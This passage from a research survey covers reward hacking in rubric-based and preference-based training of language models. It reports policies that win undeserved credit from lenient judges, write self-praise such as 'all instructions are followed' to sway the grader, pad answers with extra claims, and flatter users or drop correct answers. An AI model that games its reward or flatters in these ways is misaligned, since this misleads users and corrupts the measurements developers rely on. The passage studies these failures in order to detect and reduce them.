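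Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of the credit a policy gains during training is undeserved. Every 25 steps, they took the policy's answers to 300 test prompts and found the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

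If the training judge newly accepts ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40 percent. A criterion that only two of the three panel models reject does not count as rejected, which makes the measure conservative.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to small policies.

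The rate can rise even if the policy misleads the judge no more often than before. If 60 new credits are deserved and 40 are not, the rate is 40 percent. If the deserved credits then fall to 20 while the undeserved ones stay at 40, the rate is 67 percent. This probably explains part of the rise, because the medical policy's real gains had run out by the middle of training. The panel's score for it rose from 24.6 percent before training to 37.9 percent at step 250, then fell to 36.0 percent by step 450, while the weak judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint.

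The policy therefore kept most of its gains. It was overoptimized, but the panel still graded it 11 points higher than the untrained model. Under the strict definition in *Correlated Proxies*, hacking requires the true reward to fall below its starting level, and judge errors alone didn't cause that.

Results were similar on HealthBench, which used different rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues report that it lost a quarter of its gain, but these scores show a loss of about a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 percent at step 350 and ended at 31.6 percent.

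They also checked the judges against medical and science experts, who had graded about 3,200 criteria in each subject. On macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passed and failed criteria, the panel models scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel models did, so some of the credit that the panel rejects in the strong judge's runs may be deserved. The comparison is indirect, because the experts graded answers from older GPT-4 models against different rubrics.

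### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 read both sides' explanations and described each error in one sentence without mentioning the subject matter. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three types of roughly equal size. The examples in the table are invented and concern a patient who has just started warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting.

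| Type of error | Share (%) | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0 | Advises regular blood tests and a steady intake of vitamin K | Advice to have regular blood tests |
| Implied content counted as stated | 34.6 | States that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | Advice to ask a pharmacist before taking painkillers |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4 | Gives 2 to 3 as the usual target for the clotting test | A remark that the doctor will keep the clotting test in a safe range |

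A hurried reader might also give credit in all three examples. The judge's instructions said that an answer must meet every part of a criterion, except where the criterion only gives examples. Even so, the most common specific error, at 32.9 percent of all cases, was giving credit when an answer had only one of two required elements. Atomic criteria, which each test a single requirement, would prevent many of these errors.

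The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and these proportions hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect a general difficulty in checking rubrics rather than one model's blind spots. The classification assumes that the panel was always right, because GPT-5.4, which was also a member of the panel, had to explain why the training judge was wrong.

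### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge at all. Their *self-internalization gap* compares how the policy answers with and without the rubric in front of it. At each checkpoint, the policy reads a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers. The researchers then compute how probable the same policy finds those answers when it sees only the prompt:

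gap = average per token of [log π(y|x) − log π(y|x, rubric)]

Here y is an answer written with the rubric provided. The gap is normally negative because the policy is less likely to write y without the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the answers the policy writes without the rubric become more like those it writes with it.

The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score across the three policy sizes, while stopping where the training reward peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points.

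In the same measurements, the untrained policy earned 75 percent of the available marks from the panel in medicine when its prompt included the criteria. Without the criteria, the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38 percent. Training therefore fell well short of what the policy could already do, and much of what the policy has to learn is to anticipate the rubric's criteria.

A developer can use the gap to spot a lenient judge but not a poor rubric, because a policy that had perfectly learned an incomplete list of criteria would have a gap of zero.

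### Answers that vouch for themselves

The errors in the table concern an answer's content, but a policy can also write text that influences the judge directly. He, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow long, detailed instructions. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge found that it met every criterion, and 0 otherwise. Early in the experiments, it began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers.

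In one example, the prompt was for a few jokes about the numbers one to ten for a kindergarten class. The policy followed most of the jokes with a note on which requirements they met, added a claim that it had revised the second joke, and then printed the whole set again with the notes. In another example, the policy wrote a party invitation, counted the exclamation marks, and rewrote the invitation several times to correct the number.

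He and colleagues took two countermeasures. First, they trained the judge on examples of people grading answers criterion by criterion and giving their reasons, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching human verdicts. Its agreement with people, measured by F1, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Second, they added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the answer be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence be complete.

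Under their all-or-nothing reward, an answer that fails either of these criteria scores zero, whereas in a weighted sum it would lose only a few points.

He and colleagues say that the added criteria "fully address this issue", but they don't report how many self-evaluations occurred before and after the change. Their evidence is a pair of printed answers for each countermeasure. The invitation written by the policy with the trained judge stops after one version and has no self-evaluation, but it still doesn't follow the user's instructions. It has ten exclamation marks where the user asked for five, and it capitalizes "dragons" in the one paragraph where the user asked for an exception. Overall scores improved from 51.4 to 58.1 percent on their own benchmark and from 37.4 to 40.3 percent on another, MultiChallenge.

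### Which biases a policy finds

Ordinary training runs don't reveal why a policy finds one weakness in a judge and not another, since nobody knows all the weaknesses in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting them. Their environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary judge's score:

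proxy reward = clean reward + α · b

A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 if it doesn't, and α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a specific layout. The clean reward comes from the ordinary judge and serves as the reference. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on two prompt sets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench, for eight runs in total.

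In six runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the proxy reward kept rising while the clean reward stalled or fell. The policy never exploited the blessings bonus on VerInstruct or the layout bonus on HealthBench, perhaps because such features are rare in answers to those prompts.

To find when the hacking began, they looked for the first step at which the gap between proxy and clean reward and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often.

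They then computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. This is the odds that a good answer (clean reward above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a worse answer has it. A ratio of 1 means the feature is unrelated to quality, and a ratio below 1 means good answers have it less often than worse ones.

| Prompts | Planted bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
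|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each set of prompts, the policy found a bonus sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training towards good answers also makes the features they happen to have more common, which gives the policy more chances to find a feature that earns the bonus. This training initially works against a feature that tends to accompany worse answers. Six runs are little evidence for a general rule, but the order stayed the same as α varied from 0.3 to 1.0.

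Once the policy had found a bonus, the rewarded feature spread faster if the policy could produce it easily. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the layout 66 percent of the time and the other three at least 95 percent. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly. On VerInstruct, it took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

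Self-praise took the longest to appear and reduced performance the most. On HealthBench, the untrained policy scored 42.8. Training without a planted bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The policies that exploited bonuses for particular words or blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, losing most of the benefit of training but staying above the untrained policy. A developer who saw no exploitation in the first 400 steps could therefore still see the most harmful kind later.

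Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent that reads the training logs without access to the clean reward. It compares early answers with late ones to find the step at which the model begins to use a shortcut. Its best version found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by a total of 120 steps. Simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, missed the hacking in three runs.

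Real judges have many overlapping biases, most of which are probably weaker than a bonus of 0.5. The clean reward also comes from a model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose own biases the experiment can't detect.

### Gaps in the list

Better judges reduced the exploitation rate in the Scale AI experiments, so Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether a good enough judge would solve the problem. They compared the untrained policy's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when it didn't. The same models judged both times, so a difference in their ability can't explain the reversal.

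Without the rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained policy improved only in completeness. Each of the three panel models, taken separately, also gave it a lower overall rating.

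Ratings fell less when a stronger judge supplied the reward. In medicine, the overall rating from GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy on only 37.6 percent of prompts.

The "rubric-free" comparison is less neutral than its name suggests. The panel's instructions list the five qualities, emphasize false claims, and include a rule that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They are in effect a short fixed rubric covering faults that the training rubrics mostly ignore. A reader who values completeness over brevity might prefer the original rubrics' scores for some of these answers, but the fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

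The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points and factual correctness by 0.42. On 718 prompts where both methods gave a clear majority, they disagreed in the expected direction on 237 and both preferred the trained policy on 250.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides a partly independent check, with three runs of each method and policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters. It scores medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each prompt. *Appropriateness* uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which played no part in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. In the smaller policy, training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained policy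 answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in verbose text.

In the same study, two judge models compared medical answers without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained policy in 66 percent of pairs and the other in 94 percent. In science, the judges disagreed, and one preferred the untrained policy in 1 percent of pairs and the other in 90 percent. Both preferred the trained policy almost every time in creative writing and more often than not in dialogue. The evidence that rubric training can make answers worse overall is strong for medicine, mixed for science and absent for writing.

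### Why additions pay

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to presence-based criteria and 8.6 percent to absence-based ones. The table shows how much of each category the policy satisfied before and after training with the strong judge in medicine.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight (%) | Met before (%) | Met after (%) |
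|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Absence of errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Absence of other unwanted content | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without understanding the case. Specific statements carried half the weight but improved much less. Overall, the satisfaction rate for presence-based criteria rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the rate for absence-based criteria fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

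The imbalance is hard to avoid because a good answer has a limited number of parts but can be spoiled in endless ways. Someone writing a rubric for a question about migraine can list the main treatments and warning signs, but can't foresee every false claim or digression. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" would cover all the false claims, but the judge would need enough medical knowledge to spot them.

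A general criterion of this kind also penalizes only the first error, because an answer with one false statement has already failed it. The untrained policy already failed nearly two thirds of the criteria on errors, by weight. In those cases, it could add any number of doubtful claims for a chance to satisfy another presence-based criterion.

Answers grew during training from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. Medical answers became 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. To test whether length was related to satisfying particular criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, which removes differences in difficulty between prompts. Satisfaction of presence-based criteria correlated with length (0.53), the number of factual claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). Satisfaction of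 absence-based criteria did not correlate with length.

However, the *proportion* of claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with presence-based satisfaction (−0.01). The longer answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. This is different from a policy learning to make things up, but the additional errors could still harm a patient who acts on any one of them.

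Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They didn't train on a rubric with different weights to see whether the reversal disappeared, and they trained each configuration only once. All the verdicts on the trained policies also came from models, which may share blind spots. The obvious next experiments are to change the weights, add criteria against specific faults or update the rubric during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in rubrics before training.

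Two later studies did change the reward itself. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task so narrow that a program can compute the true reward exactly. The policy reads about a request to an access-control system, such as one that decides whether software may use a certain tool, and explains why the system allowed or blocked the request. Each request has ten features, and the program works out which of them the decision depended on. The true reward combines *recall*, which rises when the explanation names more of those features, and *precision*, which falls when it names irrelevant ones.

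When they trained a model with 4 billion parameters on the exact reward, its score on unfamiliar systems rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. They then trained it on recall alone, which works like a purely presence-based rubric. The proxy reward reached 0.974, but the true reward fell to 0.692 as the number of features cited rose from 6.1 to 7.4. Another proxy, which measured only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, had the same weakness. The true reward fell to 0.667, and in a typical explanation late in training, the policy cited eight features when three would have been enough.

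The true reward is exact, so a biased panel can't explain these losses. They show that removing the penalty for irrelevant content can by itself cause padding. The explanations didn't become unusually long, so a length limit would not have caught the padding. The loss from the second proxy recurred in all ten replication runs, although its size varied widely and only seven of the losses exceeded two standard errors. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a language model as the judge and found that it did no harm in this setting, but checking short, well-defined explanations is easier than grading medical advice.

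*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets easy points offset a missed diagnosis. The researchers showed this by editing the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

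They then grouped the existing criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if an answer met every criterion in it. Training on this reward recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 percent. Cutting the answers' length by 42 percent recovered almost nothing, so verbosity is probably more a symptom than the cause.

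The way verdicts are combined therefore accounts for a good part of the damage in medicine, so missing criteria don't fully explain it. But most of the loss remained after either change, so the gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may also contribute. The two problems reinforce each other, because easy points can make up for a missed diagnosis only if the rubric offers many of them and doesn't penalize clutter.

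### Research plans judged by human experts

Nearly all the evidence so far depends on models grading other models. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had people do the judging instead, and the results were more favourable to rubrics. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals and a rubric for each from published papers, and a second model kept the ten best criteria in each rubric. One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation of software tools for use by language models.

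The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, and only the judge could see the rubric. Such a judge is risky because a Qwen model of this type was the most lenient judge Mahmoud and colleagues considered, wrongly accepting 37 percent of medical criteria. Goel and colleagues also found models of this size too lenient, so they had their judge list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

As another safeguard, their reward counted a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, which included having no overlooked flaws and being efficient in cost and effort. Every criterion therefore also required certain faults to be absent. Plans had become much longer in early experiments, so the researchers also penalized any plan over 750 words.

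Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each pair, with 45 minutes for each assessment.

| Question | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0 |
| Better meets the stated requirements | 77.1 |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4 |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5 |
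| Clearer to carry out | 43.7 |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4 |

The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 on a scale of 1 to 10. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model for 31 goals and the untrained one for 2. Rubric training can therefore produce answers that experts prefer, even with a modest judge.

This does not refute the medical results, because Goel and colleagues limited length, checked each criterion against general guidelines and stopped training early. They monitored progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores began to diverge from the training judge's after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail. The experts saw plans from step 100, before most of this happened, and nobody has shown them plans from a longer run.

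The experts also rated 84 percent of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. These ratings support the listed criteria but don't show that the list was complete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that incompleteness was a weakness of rubrics in medicine.

Even at step 100, the experts found the trained model's plans less feasible and slightly less clear, although the reward included a guideline on cost and effort. The training judge rated the plans as more efficient over the course of training, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less efficient. The guideline was not enough because the training judge could not recognize efficient plans.

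The study also tested how well models can stand in for experts. A panel of three frontier models graded the same plans using the experts' guidelines. Cohen's kappa between the panel's majority verdict and the experts' was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues conclude that such panels are noisy on individual plans but useful in aggregate.

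## Length bias and sycophancy under each reward

Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 percent of the time. A preference reward model fitted to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula scores the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that a starting policy writes the two answers equally often and developers train it on this reward with β = 0.1. The odds of the longer answer grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so the optimal policy writes it about 98 percent of the time.

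The same arithmetic applies to any feature that raters slightly favour, such as agreement with the user. It describes an ideal case, since real answers differ in many ways at once and training only approaches the optimal policy, but it shows why a small bias in the comparisons matters. A rubric reward doesn't inherit this bias from raters' comparisons, but it can still favour length and sycophancy for other reasons.

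### How much of the gain was length

Researchers noticed early on that answers grew longer during preference training, and mostly dismissed this as a by-product of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from training depended on longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack has pairs of technical answers ranked by Stack Exchange votes, and RLCD has dialogues with two model-written replies, one written under instructions to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

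To separate the effect of length from other causes of higher reward, one study sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. Gains within buckets can't come from moving to longer answers, so their share of the total gain estimates how much of the improvement came from other causes.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
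| Pairs in which the longer answer won (%) | 55.7 | 59.6 | 63.1 |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length (%) | 2 | 53 | 27 |

On WebGPT, almost the whole gain came from longer answers. That estimate rests on few answers, because training lengthened them so much that hardly any matched the length of answers from before training. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together, and the share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15 percent. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

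In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. This reward was highest at a fixed target, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT, and fell for shorter or longer answers. Prompted language models then acted as simulated raters, comparing each policy's answers with those of the starting policy.

| Win rate over the starting policy (%) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
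|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| PPO with the length reward | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Longest of eight answers by the starting policy | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The length reward, which contained no information about quality, did about as well as a reward learned from tens of thousands of comparisons. The simulated raters may favor long answers, but the last row suggests that this doesn't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight samples gave longer answers than training on the length reward did, but those answers won less often. Training towards a length target must therefore have changed the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty was responsible, because it discourages the policy from reaching the target by repeating itself, which makes adding description easier. Without the penalty, the win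 rate on RLCD fell from 64 to 51 percent.

The reward models' scores correlated with length far more closely than the preferences in the comparison data did. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed the model's confidence on each pair over several passes of training. On most pairs, the model never became confident in either answer. When it did, it usually favoured the longer one, including in most of the cases where it was confidently wrong. Length is easy to learn, and the features that explain the choices length doesn't are hard to learn, so length comes to dominate the score.

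### Correcting a preference model for length

Some corrections for length bias change the policy's training rather than the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried a larger KL penalty, a length penalty, a rescaled reward, and removing very long answers from each batch. Compared with standard PPO, these changes always lowered the reward and usually shortened the answers, though the answers were still longer than the starting policy's. Penalizing length or removing long answers often kept the reward from rising at all, as one would expect if the policy had few ways to raise it besides writing longer answers.

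Other corrections change the comparisons. *Length balancing* discards pairs until the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer, by similar amounts. It removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and Stack, but the share of choices the WebGPT reward model predicted correctly fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The best result was on Stack, where a policy trained on the balanced data wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting policy's, and beat the standard PPO policy 57 percent of the time.

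A second change to the data added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right prompt is ranked above a preferred answer to some other prompt. This trains the reward model to check whether an answer is relevant. It halved the correlation with length on WebGPT, to 0.35, and slightly raised accuracy. The trained policy wrote 139 tokens instead of 230 and did about as well in the simulated comparisons. But on RLCD, the policy wrote more than before and did worse. None of the fixes worked on all three datasets.

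Later methods try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. A *disentangled* reward has two outputs, one trained to follow length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and developers use only the second to train the policy. Another approach corrects the finished scores by estimating how much the reward rises with length on average and subtracting that amount. Both assume that length is unrelated to quality. If a full explanation of a drug's side effects needs 300 words, subtracting the average bonus for 300 words also takes away some of the credit for explaining them. Removing the reward for length also leaves the reward for agreement in place. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that most work of this kind corrects one bias that somebody has already named.

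Length bias also affects evaluation, since a judge that scores long answers higher will favour the policy that writes them. Length-controlled scores adjust for this, and in the checklist experiment the adjustment halved the Skywork policy's lead on AlpacaEval.

### How a rubric rewards length without mentioning it

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes a grading rubric for analytical thoroughness. Under this rubric, the judge should reward answers that examine several dimensions of a topic, address edge cases and leave few important angles unexplored, and penalize superficial ones. A short answer can hardly score well, even though the word "length" does not appear in the rubric.

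Lists of specific criteria create the same incentive to add length, one sentence at a time. A rubric might have nine criteria that each reward including something and one that requires the answer to be free of errors, all with equal weight. Suppose an error-free answer meets four of the nine, and one more sentence would have a 2 percent chance of meeting each of the remaining five and a 4 percent chance of introducing an error. The expected gain is 0.10 of a criterion and the expected loss is 0.04, so adding the sentence raises the expected reward even though it will probably meet no further criteria.

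A preference reward model that has learned to favor length can keep increasing the reward as answers get longer, whereas under a rubric, extra sentences add no reward once the answer meets every criterion. In practice, the policy rarely satisfies all of a long rubric, and a lenient judge may keep giving credit for more criteria based on vague text. In the Scale AI experiments, answers grew to nearly three times their original length while their conciseness rating fell by 2.91 points.

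The obvious remedy for length bias is a criterion that rewards concision. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, includes one in its reward rules. Under it, answers should be succinct while fully addressing what the user wanted, and should avoid long itemized lists unless the task needs them.

How well such a criterion works depends on its weight and on how the judge applies it. Suppose one of ten equally weighted criteria asks for concision. A concise answer that meets five of the others scores 6/10, while a padded answer that fails on concision but meets seven of the others scores 7/10. Once an answer has failed the concision criterion, further padding doesn't lower its score. Tripling that criterion's weight reverses the order, with 8/12 for the concise answer and 7/12 for the padded one. But then an answer that stays short by leaving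 out a needed warning, and meets only four of the other criteria, also scores 7/12, the same as the padded answer that includes the warning.

Kimi K2's criterion also requires both succinctness and completeness, and judges often give credit for such compound criteria when an answer meets only one part. Moonshot reduced the problem of a fixed threshold by having the judge compare answers. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), a second instance of Kimi K2 scored pairs of answers against the rubrics. The more succinct answer in a pair can win on that criterion however long both are, so the reward still discourages padding when an answer is already too long.

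A strict word limit, like the one Goel and colleagues used for research plans, is harder to evade. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found in medical experiments that shorter answers are not necessarily better.

### What preference models reward when the user is wrong

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first established that sycophancy was widespread by testing five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 percent, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

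To see whether human preferences could cause sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic used to train its assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. A logistic regression on these labels predicted the human choice with 71.3 percent accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

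No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But by the same calculation as for length, if a feature wins 56 percent of otherwise equal comparisons, training at β = 0.1 raises the policy's chance of producing it from 50 to 92 percent.

They then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The user stated a misconception, and the preference model scored an answer that agreed with it and one that corrected it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates the preference for falsehood, because the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 samples according to another preference model, so length and detail also favoured them. A fairer test used corrections that explained why the user was wrong. These usually scored higher, but on the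 hardest misconceptions the preference model still preferred the agreeing answer 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also favoured the explained corrections less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. Best-of-n sampling made answers repeat users' mistakes less often, but biased feedback and repeated mistakes became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Sharma and colleagues also began each dialogue with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to give them. With this exchange added, the same preference model selected less sycophantic answers, so a written instruction changed what the learned reward favoured without any new comparisons.

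### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a policy more sycophantic. Consider a prompt in which the user holds a false belief, and let p be the starting policy's chance of agreeing with it. For the optimal policy, the change in that chance is

p·(1 − p)·(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all of them. (Their paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.) Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p·(1 − p) is small when the starting policy almost never agrees with the falsehood, because there is little agreement to amplify.

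When β is large, so that optimization is weak, the comparison depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can decide it. Suppose a policy agrees half the time and every correction gets a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers get 0, and the tenth, which is unusually well written, gets 2. Corrections then have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.2, and at β = 1 the policy agrees only 38 percent of the time. At β = 0.25 it agrees 85 percent of the time, almost always with the well-written kind of answer. A developer who tested only weak optimization would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

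Only comparisons that pair an agreeing answer with a correcting one can create a gap in average reward between the two groups. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, that gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins such a comparison. A few falsehoods that raters firmly reject can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If agreement wins 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward favours correction even though agreement wins more often.

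Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, and for each one a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, while the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts. Where agreeing answers scored higher, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common as n grew, and on the other prompts it made agreement rarer. This test is somewhat circular because reward scores both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, though different models wrote the answers for the two steps.

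That finding counts against a stronger claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) that more preference data can never remove sycophancy. The paper argues that agreement correlates with perceived quality, and that choosing between two answers can't separate agreement from quality. But preference data can separate them if it includes pairs in which a good correction beats a pleasant falsehood. It is difficult to get raters to recognize such corrections on hard questions.

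Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. They prove that a suitable penalty stops training from increasing agreement while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The penalty in effect adds one absence-based criterion to a learned reward. But it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy trained against the detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They didn't test the penalty in training.

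They also conjecture that independent raters would produce a less sycophantic reward. Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the misconception. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the change to too much weight on short-term preference signals in post-training. One such signal is a user's immediate approval, which reflects whether the answer pleased them, usually before they can find out whether the advice was any good. The incident fits the theory, but a single product update can't show how much of the change came from one reward.

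### Sycophancy before preference training

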